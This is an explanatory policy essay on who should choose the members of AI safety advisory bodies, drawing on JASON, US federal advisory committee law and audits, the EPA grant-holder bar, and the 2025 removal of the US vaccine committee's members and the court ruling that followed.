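# Who should choose the members of independent AI safety advisory bodies

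## Three ways to choose the members of an advisory body

An advisory body is a group of outside experts that gives advice but does not make the decision. Governments, international organisations and companies set up these bodies to help with technical questions their own staff cannot settle, or to check their staff's conclusions. A body's sponsor is the agency, government or company that sets it up, pays for it or receives its advice. Several sponsors now seek such advice on the risks of advanced AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on applying the EU's AI law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an expert panel that advises Bengio on its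 content.

Whoever picks the members of an advisory body has a large say in what it will conclude. Suppose a government wants a panel to find that a new AI model is safe enough to release. It can get that result without editing the report or pressuring anyone, by appointing ten well-qualified people who have each already written that the dangers are remote. A government that wants grounds to block a model can use the same method. Every member of either panel may be competent, sincere and free of any stake in the outcome, so a critic who checks the members one by one will find nothing wrong.

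### How advice differs from orders and tests

Most advisory committees to the US government work under a 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The law makes their recommendations non-binding and leaves the final decisions to federal officials (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, 2024). A regulator, by contrast, can give a company orders and punish it for ignoring them, and a company's board can dismiss the chief executive.

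Frontier AI evaluators are organisations, such as the US non-profit METR, that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some governments run their own testing bodies, known as AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators produce evidence by experimenting on models, while an advisory body usually reads evidence others have produced and judges what follows from it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues for separating such jobs, with lawmakers defining the risks, standards bodies writing the criteria and evaluators applying them, so that no institution checks compliance with rules it wrote.

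Advice can have force even when it isn't binding. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, cites the Swedish Lagrådet, a council of senior judges who state publicly whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes on it. The judges cannot stop the law, but a government that goes ahead against their view has to explain itself in public. This influence depends on the public believing that the judges reached their view freely, so it matters how the members are chosen.

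### The three rules

Sponsor appointment means the sponsor picks the members itself. Stuessy and Marchsteiner report that in the US system, the head of the agency that receives the advice has the final say over who sits on a committee, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise.

Under self-perpetuating selection, sitting members choose their successors. JASON, a group of academic scientists that has advised the US government on defence and other technical problems since 1960, has always picked its own members.

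In balanced nomination, candidates come from an open call or several outside nominators, and the final list must meet a rule on the mix of expertise, viewpoint or origin. The European Commission allowed at most three nationals of any country on its scientific panel on AI and preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified.

Real bodies often combine these methods. The Commission, as sponsor, made the final choice of members for its panel, but the nationality cap and the gender preference constrained that choice. US law requires federal committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints, so an agency head who appoints a committee is also, on paper, working under a balance rule. How the two methods differ in practice depends on how tightly the rule binds the person choosing.

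### The steps of selection

Selection begins with the question the body will answer, before anyone proposes a name. A panel that must decide whether a model meets the company's own safety threshold may never get to discuss whether the threshold is any good. The White House budget office told US agencies to fix the question before choosing reviewers in its peer review bulletin, published in the Federal Register (2005). The order matters because an agency that already knows the names can word its question to avoid their objections. The question also determines who counts as qualified. *Our Study Process* describes how staff of the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory institution, agree a written task with the sponsor and then use it to work out what expertise and perspectives the committee needs. The sponsor loses all control over the study once the task and budget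 are final, but by then it has helped define the task that guides the choice of members.

The next step is nomination. For US federal committees, members of Congress, officials, professional societies, former committee members and the general public may all nominate candidates, but the agency is free to pass over every outside suggestion.

Somebody then has to screen the candidates for conflicts of interest, meaning financial or similar stakes that could impair their judgement. Whether a member is screened can depend on the type of appointment. US agencies appoint some members as special government employees, who are outside experts chosen for their own judgement and bound by federal ethics rules. They appoint others to represent an interest group, such as an industry or a labour union, and do not review these members for conflicts of interest. Under its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*,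 the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, leaves much of the screening to the national academies that nominate candidates, since they know them first-hand. This is sensible, but it means that the academies vet their own nominees.

Some founders divide the appointment of members among more than one person or body. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* records that the Secretary-General proposed the 40 members of the United Nations' AI panel and the General Assembly then appointed them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for governing a single national project to build highly capable AI, describes a more elaborate division at the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors safety at nuclear weapons sites. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to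 help the president choose, the president appoints the members, a majority of the Senate must confirm them, and no political party may hold more than three of the five seats.

A member who expects to lose the seat over an unwelcome finding has a reason not to write it, so the power to remove members, or not to renew them, matters as much as the power to appoint them. In the US system, an agency head can dismiss individual members or a whole committee at will (Feinstein and Hemel 2020, *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*). An agency can also let a committee it created on its own authority lapse, since these normally end after two years unless the agency renews their charter. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce independence to two questions, who can remove a member and who pays them. They propose a body to judge what AI companies disclose about who controls their systems. Its members would serve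 fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their outline leaves a gap in these protections because it does not specify who would appoint the first members.

As a last step, Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay members from a common pool, with no contributor allowed to give more than 20 per cent of it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a similar arrangement for evaluators, in which a separate fund administrator would select, assign and pay them so that AI companies no longer hire their own.

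JASON's history shows why each step is worth examining separately. Late in 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had paid for much of JASON's work for 42 years, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports that JASON's members decided the three fell short of their standards and refused. DARPA cancelled its $1.5 million contract, and the group spent about three months looking for money before it neared a somewhat smaller deal with another Pentagon office. In 2019 a senior Pentagon official refused to renew that sponsorship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. A nuclear security agency sponsored the group for a while, and Congress ordered the Defense Department to keep using it. The department then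 requested no money for JASON, and the House of Representatives added $3 million itself. JASON's day-to-day management also depends on a government contract. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* carries a May 2026 notice in which the Pentagon was looking for organisations to manage the group, by then about 70 scholars, when the existing contract expired that August.

JASON kept control of its membership. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) calls JASON's members the world's most independent defence science advisers, which is fair as far as their appointment goes. But the group depended on its sponsors for money, and this twice nearly ended it. Its control over membership is also limited, because new members must be able to get a government security clearance.

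### Four things that "independent" may mean

The independence that matters most for advice is members' freedom to reach and publish a conclusion that the sponsor or the reviewed company dislikes, without losing their seat, income or access. In everyday use, "independent" can mean at least four things: that members have no financial ties to the companies whose products they judge, that they are free of political control, that the group has varied viewpoints, or simply that members know the subject and work elsewhere. A body can have some of these qualities without the others.

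The budget office's bulletin in the Federal Register treats expertise, balance, independence and conflict of interest as separate tests. Its discussion of ties to the government is more detailed than most. Under the bulletin, a university scientist who wins a competitive government grant for their own idea can generally still give the agency independent advice, because the agency had little influence over the research. A scientist with a consulting contract from the same agency has a weaker claim to independence, and some people think the same of a scientist who has reviewed for the agency repeatedly.

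People often confuse a conflict of interest with an opinion. Suppose a researcher owns shares in an AI company and believes its models are dangerous, while a professor owns none and thinks the danger is exaggerated. Only the researcher has a conflict of interest, even though the researcher's opinion runs against it. The researcher can sell the shares or step aside, but the professor can't do the same with an opinion, so the sensible response is to also appoint somebody who disagrees. The National Academies, for example, expect committee members to have points of view, try to balance them across the committee, and allow any member to publish a dissent. They normally disqualify candidates who have a conflict of interest, and in the rare cases where they consider a conflict unavoidable, they disclose it to the public.

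The InterAcademy Partnership asks prospective members to sign a statement about conflicts of interest. The statement does not cover bias, which the Partnership considers too subjective for it to judge. But it asks the nominating academies to consider whether a candidate has ever taken a position that casts doubt on their ability to respect other views.

The four qualities can conflict, and in AI the sharpest conflict is between expertise and freedom from financial ties. A few companies hold much of the knowledge of how the most advanced models work. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the people able to supervise an AI laboratory have often worked for one, or will. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, adds that many experts in the field hold equity in those companies. As a compromise, it would bar the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the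 audited company but let other team members hold some if they disclose it. The European Commission was stricter and required every candidate for its scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider. Most of the members it chose work in universities. That panel should be freer of financial ties than a team of former company engineers, but it may know less about how the companies train their newest models.

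Medicine has long had this problem. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005), a study of 92 members of advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration, calls it the "shared pool" dilemma because the government and the industry it regulates want the same scientists.

Variety and expertise also clash. When DARPA dropped JASON, a DARPA spokesperson complained that the group had too many physicists. JASON's members answered that they had been adding biologists, chemists and computer scientists for years, but that the standards of expertise were high. Several members suspected that DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda. Each side could claim to be defending good advice, and agreeing that the group should be "independent" would not have settled the argument.

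### The case for each rule

One argument for letting the sponsor appoint members is that the sponsor makes the decision and has to answer for it. Voters can punish a president for choosing bad advisers, but they have no such power over scientists who elect each other. Feinstein and Hemel argue that US committees make agencies more responsive to elections, because they give a new administration a source of expertise besides the permanent civil service. In two of their four case studies, an outside committee helped political appointees carry out their programme over the opposition of career staff. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, this may reassure critics who worry that career officials answer too little to voters. A company that sponsors a body answers to its directors and owners instead, but the logic is similar, since somebody identifiable chose the advisers and can be blamed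 for them.

The argument for letting sitting members choose is that experts are better at recognising expertise. An official with no training in machine learning will find it hard to tell a leading researcher from a confident talker, while people who have worked with the candidates usually can. Letting members choose also removes the easiest way to bias the advice. The Federation of American Scientists argues that outsiders cannot skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies, because JASON's members are not appointed by anyone outside the group. *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a further risk of losing valuable expertise in the quest for neutrality, since a convener who worries mainly about how a panel will look may turn away the people who know most.

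The main argument for balanced nomination is legitimacy. An advisory body's only power is persuasion, and a panel drawn from one camp or one country may be right and still persuade nobody outside it. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the United Nations panel can give governments a common base of evidence only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a government that has sent its own expert can less easily dismiss the result as foreign propaganda. The budget office also reasons, in its Federal Register bulletin, that reviewers with competing scientific views can produce a sharper and more focused review, and that an agency may win more respect for its reviewers' independence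 if it asks the public and professional societies for names.

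## US federal advisory committees and the rule of fair balance

Since 1972, sponsors of US federal advisory committees have appointed the members under a legal duty to keep the membership balanced. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 committees under this system in the 2023 fiscal year, 264 of them at the Department of Health and Human Services. Audits and lawsuits over the past half century give some idea of how far a balance rule restrains a sponsor that would rather ignore it.

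### Why Congress passed the Act

Before 1972 nobody knew how many advisory committees the federal government had. In its report *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972), the House Committee on Government Operations could only estimate that there were between 2,600 and 3,200, including interagency committees. One agency first listed 383, then corrected the figure to 420 and later to 511. The White House budget office told Congress that it could fix the problem without a law, but nearly 25 months after promising a new directive it had not issued one, and it had never assigned more than one employee to the task.

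The House committee also worried about who sat on these bodies. It described a council that several national business organisations had formed at the budget office's request. When council members met officials to discuss a questionnaire for a national inventory of industrial waste, only industry had representatives there, and conservation, clean-water and consumer groups had none.

Congress responded with the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972). Under the Act, a committee cannot meet until its sponsor has filed a charter that sets out its purpose, duties, cost and expected lifespan. Meetings must be open to the public unless the sponsor can cite an exemption in freedom of information law, and the public can read the committee's minutes and working papers. The membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and in the functions the committee performs. The Act also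 requires safeguards to stop the appointing authority or any special interest from inappropriately influencing the advice.

The first two requirements are easy to check, because a charter is either on file or not and a meeting is either open or closed. The last two are vaguer. Congress did not define balance or set a penalty for failing to achieve it. It wrote both requirements as guidelines for its own committees to use when drafting new laws, and told the president and agency heads to follow them "to the extent they are applicable". It also gave the sponsor considerable control over an advisory committee's work. A federal officer must attend every meeting, can adjourn it, and approves the agenda unless the committee advises the president.

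Some groups fall outside these rules. Congress later wrote a separate section of the Act for the National Academies. Subcommittees that report only to their parent committee are mostly exempt. So are groups that officials assemble to exchange facts or hear individual opinions. The Energy Department claimed this last exemption for its 2025 climate group.

### Filling one seat

In April 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervises the committee system, announced its own advisory committee on open government. Suppose a law professor who studied public access to official records wanted a seat.

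The GSA first needed a charter. Because no statute required this committee, the GSA had to show that it was in the public interest and that no existing committee could do the job. It also had to write a membership balance plan. GSA's guidance *Preparing Membership Balance Plans* told agencies to explain which points of view a committee needed and how they would reach people who held them. The plan also had to list, by position, the officials who would propose candidates and those who would confirm that the membership was balanced. Balance did not require equal numbers of members on each side. GSA's *OG FAC Membership Balance Plan* tied the committee's membership to its job, which was to advise on the government's published commitments to openness.

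A professor could respond to a public call. The General Services Administration's *Notice of Intent To Establish a Federal Advisory Committee* (2024) invited nominations of people with expertise in fields including access to information, anti-corruption and media freedom.

Next, the GSA had to decide in what capacity the professor would serve. If it wanted the professor's own judgement, it would appoint them as a special government employee. Congress created this category in 1962, with looser conflict-of-interest rules than ordinary officials face, because the stricter rules had made it hard to recruit outside experts. The professor would still have to disclose their finances. A criminal statute would also bar them from any matter likely to have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests, unless the agency granted a waiver.

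If the GSA instead wanted the views of a newspaper association, it could appoint the professor as that association's representative member, and the conflict-of-interest statutes would not apply. Federally registered lobbyists may also serve as representatives, but not as individual experts. The reasoning is that everyone knows whom a representative speaks for.

Finally, the GSA's Administrator appointed every member for a term of one to three years. Outsiders had no vote on the final list, but they could at least compare it with the needs the agency had stated in its balance plan.

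### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed this system several times. In 1998 it surveyed committee members, who generally viewed their committees favourably, including their balance. Their answers are weak evidence of balance, because the survey did not include the people whom agencies had passed over.

For *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), GAO auditors reviewed the appointment procedures of nine departments and agencies that relied heavily on scientific committees, examined how each one managed a particular committee, and read members' confidential financial disclosure forms. They did not judge whether any member had a conflict of interest or whether any committee was balanced, so the study is good evidence about procedure but cannot show how often bad procedure produced a skewed panel.

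Its main finding was that the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when they wanted independent expert advice. Part of the cause was 1982 guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which sets ethics rules for the executive branch. The guidance let a representative speak for any "recognizable group of persons", and agencies had stretched this to cover fields of expertise. A microbiologist could sit on a food safety committee as a representative of microbiology, and nobody would check whether a food company was paying them.

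The auditors also found that most agencies did not systematically collect information about candidates' views, such as their past public statements on the subject. Agencies need this information to meet their legal duty to balance viewpoints. Of the nine, only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected it consistently for its special government employees and used it to balance its committees.

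GAO recommended that agencies ask the public for nominations, interview candidates with a fixed set of questions, and publish how they find and screen members. For controversial subjects, it also suggested inviting public comment on the proposed members before the committee starts work. Some of these ideas came from the National Academies and from the EPA's Science Advisory Board, which had changed its procedures after a critical GAO report in 2001.

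GAO's page for *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) lists 16 recommendations, counting those made to two agencies twice, and marks 13 as implemented. The ethics office did the most, telling agencies in 2004 and 2005 that expertise alone does not make somebody a representative and that using the representative category to avoid financial disclosure was improper. The GSA added each member's category, and the group each representative speaks for, to its committee database.

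The recommendations about balance were carried out less fully, even where GAO marked them as implemented. Instead of issuing formal guidance on assessing candidates' views, the GSA put examples of good practice in its training materials. It did the same for the recommendation that agencies publish how they choose members, saying it was reluctant to direct agencies without statutory authority. Neither office agreed to make agencies ask representatives about their personal interests, so a consumer group's representative could own shares in a company under discussion without having to tell the agency.

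Good practice was also easily lost. The EPA had been the best of the nine agencies in 2004, but a GAO audit in 2019 found that in fiscal year 2018 it had appointed 20 members to its two most prominent committees, the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, without the written staff rationale that its own process called for. Across the agency, ethics officials had not signed and dated 17 of the 74 disclosure forms that the auditors checked.

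### The EPA's bar on its own grant holders

By then the EPA was also in court over a directive that its Administrator, Scott Pruitt, had issued in October 2017. It barred anyone holding an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's 22 advisory committees. Pruitt argued that members who took the agency's money could not advise it independently, and said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years.

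The argument has some merit, since a scientist who depends on a sponsor's money may hesitate to annoy that sponsor. But it is hard to reconcile with the budget office's peer review bulletin, which generally counts scientists who win competitive grants as independent. The directive was also selective, because it exempted state, tribal and local governments that held EPA grants and did not bar scientists with industry funding from serving. Academic environmental scientists often rely on EPA grants, so the directive could change the mix of opinions on a committee without mentioning opinions.

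The directive led Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, to give up her part in an EPA grant to keep her seat on the clean air committee. She and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the directive left the committees unbalanced and open to inappropriate influence. A federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed the case in 2019, partly on the ground that the Act gave courts no usable standard for judging such claims.

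### Whether a court can measure balance

There is no agreed measure of balance. An agency could sort candidates for an air pollution panel by discipline, employer, region or politics, and a panel that is balanced on one count may be unbalanced on another. The American Institute of Physics' science policy bulletin noted that even the GAO had not addressed how wide a range of views a balanced committee needs. In *Fairly Balanced*, an article on competing readings of the phrase, Brown doubts that anyone can keep politics out of the question. Brown argues that people who demand science advice free of politics politicise it as much as their opponents do, because they imply that science can resolve political disputes.

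The Act's reference to a committee's functions narrows the problem a little. In the early 1980s anti-hunger campaigners sued over a presidential commission of business executives seeking savings in federal programmes, because it had no member representing people on food aid. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC accepted that Congress had wanted people directly affected by a committee's work to have some representation. The court drew this from the Act's legislative history, according to the GSA's Federal Register proposal *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2023). The campaigners still lost, because the commission's stated job was to supply private-sector management skills. On this reading, whoever writes a committee's charter helps to decide which viewpoints it must include.

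The same court split three ways in 1989 in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, in which consumer advocates complained that they had no seat on a food safety committee. Judge Laurence Silberman thought courts should not hear such cases, because the possible viewpoints are practically endless and choosing among them is a political judgement. Judge Harry Edwards thought the Act does not leave the decision entirely to the agency, and would have ruled for the advocates. The third judge agreed that the court could review the question but found the committee balanced enough, so the advocates lost. Fifteen years later, GAO auditors examined this same committee in their review of the Department of Agriculture.

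Other courts have divided in the same way. A federal appeals court in the South held in 1999 that judges could enforce fair balance. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against a public health group that sought representation on industry trade committees, because it found no meaningful standard to apply.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the judges who were willing to review claims about balance. It accepted that agencies have wide discretion but held that courts can identify its limits. An agency head must at least consider whether a new restriction on membership would give special interests more influence. A judge can check this without a theory of perfect balance, much as anyone could see that the industry-only meeting on industrial waste was one-sided. The court revived the lawsuit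 and sent it back to the lower court without deciding whether the directive had broken the Act.

Also in 2020, a federal court in New York struck down the directive in a separate case because the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier practice. The EPA did not appeal. The appeals court in Washington found the same fault that April. US agencies must give reasons for nearly everything they do, and that duty ended the grant bar before any court had ruled on whether the bar upset the balance of the committees.

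### The rule since December 2025

The GSA's regulation, at section 102-3.60 of title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is meant to turn fair balance into steps an agency can follow. From 1983 the GSA required agencies to describe how they planned to achieve balance, and from 1989 it also told them to consider "a cross-section of those directly affected, interested, and qualified". The plan was compulsory only for committees that agencies chose to create. By Stuessy and Marchsteiner's figures, about three committees in five were outside that group because a statute or the president required them.

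In April 2024 the GSA rewrote the regulation. The new version kept the plan and required agencies to state their conclusions about which points of view a committee needed. It also urged them to consider people with "lived experience" of the subject and to reach underserved communities.

That version lasted about 20 months. In *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision* (2025), GSA said it would revise the rule to match three of President Trump's executive orders, two of them on deregulation. The replacement, *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), took effect on 16 December 2025. GSA reasoned that regulations should contain little that a statute does not require, and the Act does not mention a balance plan. In January 2026 a new Administrator personally approved the rule again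 to protect it from legal challenge, according to GSA's *Updating the FMR To Align With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2026).

The current regulations, published online in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), no longer include a separate balance plan or a duty to state conclusions about viewpoints. They also no longer refer to lived experience or underserved communities. Agencies "should consider" who might be affected by a committee's advice and what perspectives would help, and should then conduct broad outreach.

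An agency that creates a committee should still include its criteria for choosing members in a written statement of why the committee is in the public interest. The agency must publish that statement in the Federal Register. But a list of criteria may be much shorter than a plan that identifies who proposes candidates and who checks the committee's balance.

The regulation also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Act's own requirement of fair balance still applies, and plaintiffs have since relied on it in the lawsuit over the vaccine committee replaced in 2025, but they can cite fewer specific duties than they could have under the 2024 version.

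Agency heads must develop procedures to keep the appointing authority from inappropriately influencing a committee's advice, but the appointing authority is usually the agency head. The appointing authority also has sole discretion over how long members serve, unless a statute or presidential order provides otherwise.

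## The US vaccine committee replaced in 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the US government since 1964 on who should get which vaccines. It reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The health secretary appoints its members. In 2025 a new secretary removed all of them at once, so the committee is a good example of what a sponsor can do to a panel it appoints.

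The committee's advice has unusual legal weight. The CDC's director can adopt or reject a recommendation, but once the director adopts one, federal law requires private insurers to cover the vaccine at no charge. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must also cover it, and a federal programme that buys vaccines for children follows the committee's list. A secretary who wants to change which vaccines Americans can get for free therefore has a strong reason to care who sits on the committee.

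### From a two-year search to two days

Under the old process, filling a committee seat took about two years, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the federal court ruling on the replacement. The CDC emailed a call for candidates to past and present members, academic centres, professional societies and the 30 organisations that had a liaison role with the committee. Candidates sent a CV, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms. A steering committee then reviewed the candidates in depth and recommended nominees. The committee's balance plan called for a mix of specialties, including paediatrics, nursing and consumer issues. The secretary made the final choice, so the sponsor still appointed the members, but only after a long procedure that the department had mostly written itself.

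On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing opponent of many vaccines, removed all 17 committee members. He named the first eight replacements two days later and added others in September 2025 and January 2026. Murphy calculated that the search took less than four months even if it began the day Kennedy took office in February. The department published no call for nominations in the Federal Register and ignored its year-round online application process. Kennedy also removed medical societies from the working groups that study the evidence before a vote, calling them "special interest groups".

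The new members soon changed the committee's advice. In June 2025 they voted that flu shots should no longer contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September they recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). At the same meeting they stopped routinely recommending the COVID-19 vaccine and left the decision to each patient and doctor. In December they did the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, including the dose at birth. Kennedy's appointees split 8 to 3 on that vote.

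Rules about who chooses a panel's members cannot stop its sponsor from bypassing it. In May 2025, before the removals, Kennedy ordered the CDC, without consulting the committee, to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. In January 2026 Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's acting director, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 on the advice of the heads of three other agencies. He did not consult the committee either, although Kennedy had by then chosen all its members.

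### The ruling of 16 March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics, other medical groups and several patients had sued in July 2025 over the COVID-19 order. In November they added a claim about the committee's membership. The case, *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*, went to Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts. In his preliminary ruling in March, Murphy decided who would probably win and what should happen until the case was resolved.

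Murphy first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue, because US courts hear a case only from someone the disputed action has injured. The government argued that the make-up of an advisory committee causes nobody a legal injury. Murphy relied on a line of decisions, going back to the anti-hunger campaigners' case of 1983, which hold that when an agency ignores the requirement for fair balance, it injures the people directly affected by the committee's work. Doctors who give vaccines and patients who need them have a direct interest in a vaccine committee, and the societies' past work in its working groups was further evidence of that interest.

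The First Circuit, whose rulings bind Murphy's court, had held in 2020 that judges can review claims about balance, so Murphy could move on to finding a standard for it. The judge began with the committee's functions rather than its members' viewpoints. The committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed, limited membership to people with knowledge or experience of immunisation, such as using vaccines in medical practice, doing vaccine research or assessing whether vaccines are safe and effective. Murphy treated the charter and the balance plan as the department's own description of a balanced committee.

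Murphy then reviewed the members individually and concluded that only six of the fifteen had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Kennedy had appointed two of those six in February 2026, after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and Murphy assumed they were qualified without examining them. Of the thirteen members he did assess, he found that four had meaningful vaccine experience.

Murphy found no vaccine experience in the record for six of the other nine. They were a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. The remaining three had some relevant background, but Murphy did not consider it expertise. One was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Another had worked on the technology behind mRNA vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s, which Murphy considered too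 long ago. The third was an epidemiologist with more than two decades of research on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases.

The last of these judgements is the easiest to dispute. Under the balance plan, "multi-disciplinary expertise in public health" also qualified, and an infectious disease epidemiologist could reasonably claim to have it. Murphy acknowledged that the members might have more relevant experience than appeared in the record. The government had offered little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, so it is partly responsible for the count.

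The case also rested on the hurried search. Murphy treated the department's failure to follow its own procedures as strong evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to balance. The department also gave no reason for dropping those procedures, the same fault that had ended the EPA's grant bar. Since these grounds were enough, Murphy did not rule on the plaintiffs' claim that Kennedy had unduly influenced the committee.

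Murphy suspended the appointments of the 13 members, every vote the committee had taken since they joined, and the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. The plaintiffs had asked for a ban on committee meetings. The government had asked the court, if it found a problem, to suspend only enough members to restore balance. Murphy refused the government's request because the faulty process had tainted the whole group, and because choosing which members to remove would have meant the court was designing the committee. The ruling did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed.

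### The case for letting the secretary choose

The government has a serious argument for the removals, starting with its accountability to voters as the committee's sponsor. Nobody elected the 17 members. When the department announced the removals, it said that the previous administration had appointed all of them and that the new one could not have chosen a majority until 2028 if they had served out their terms. A government that wins an election on a promise to change health policy can fairly ask why its predecessor's advisers should remain for most of its term.

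Kennedy's second argument, made in a Wall Street Journal article published on the day of the removals, was that the committee had long-standing conflicts of interest and that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies, including companies that sell vaccines. If that money did affect their judgement, careful screening by a steering committee of like-minded colleagues might not have caught it. The department also defended the people it chose, on the grounds that all of them held advanced degrees and that they came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. A vaccine panel might gain from a heart specialist who understands a rare side effect, or from a statistician with no career in the field to protect.

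Woodward and Zorn (2026) set out the legal argument in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the Justice Department's request for a fast appeal. They argue that courts can review only an agency's final decisions, and that appointing a committee member is at least two steps short of one, because the committee must vote and the director must then adopt the result. They say the 2020 ruling on the EPA's grant bar was different because it concerned a written directive, whereas Kennedy issued no directive and made a series of appointments over seven months. They also warn that the ruling under appeal gives judges a template for checking the credentials of advisers across the government.

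The accountability argument is the most important of these for the design of advisory bodies. Its weakness is that the department could already overrule the committee, since the CDC's director could reject any recommendation. If Kennedy disagreed with the old committee, the department could have rejected its advice in public and defended that choice to voters. Choosing new advisers who agree with the secretary makes accountability harder, because his policy then reaches the public as the finding of an expert panel. Hardly anyone was misled in this case, since the removals were front-page news, but a sponsor who replaced members one by one as their terms ended might attract much less notice.

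The argument about industry money supports a narrower remedy than the one Kennedy chose. A department can review each member's finances and remove or recuse those with conflicts of interest. Kennedy dismissed everyone, whatever their finances, and filled the seats through a faster process that left less time to vet the new members. Most research on whether industry ties change how committee members vote has focused on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

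### What *Kennedy v. Braidwood* adds

Less than three weeks after the removals, the Supreme Court decided a case about a different health panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening tests and other preventive care. Insurers must pay for what it recommends under the same part of the law that covers vaccines. Employers who objected argued that the task force's members held too much power without Senate confirmation. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It reasoned that the members answer to the secretary, whom the Senate has confirmed, because he can remove them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect.

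The decision did not concern the vaccine committee, but it helps the government's general position. When a panel's findings have legal force, the sponsor's power to dismiss its members may be part of what makes the panel lawful. Congress could probably give members of a purely advisory panel fixed terms and protection from dismissal. If it gave the same protection to a panel whose findings bind companies, it might also have to require that the president appoint the members and the Senate confirm them. This problem will arise for any law that ties an AI company's duties to an expert panel's findings.

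After *Braidwood*, the plaintiffs also have to persuade judges that the vaccine committee has little enough power to count as advisory but enough influence for its membership to harm them. Murphy asked both sides whether the ruling had taken the committee outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers bodies that give advice. Woodward and Zorn report that the plaintiffs said no, because a recommendation has no effect until the director adopts it. The government now uses that answer to argue that the choice of members has injured nobody, because the director's decision is what counts. But the committee can be both advisory and influential in practice, since the CDC put into effect all three of the committee votes that the plaintiffs challenged.

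### Expertise is easier to judge than viewpoint

The plaintiffs complained that the new members knew too little about vaccines and that most of them shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines. Judge Murphy decided the case on the first complaint, reasoning that a committee of non-experts cannot represent the range of opinion among experts because its members do not hold expert opinions.

Ruling on the members' qualifications was safer for a court, because a judge can compare a CV with a charter without having an opinion about vaccines. Ruling on the balance of viewpoints would have meant deciding how many sceptics a vaccine panel ought to have, the sort of question that led other courts to refuse these cases.

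But a careful sponsor could get around this test. Fifteen veteran vaccine researchers who all thought the childhood schedule called for too many vaccines would have passed the test that the thirteen failed, and the plaintiffs would have had to win on viewpoint alone. The test also wouldn't help a critic who thought the old committee's 17 members were all too favourable to vaccines, because every one of them was well qualified.

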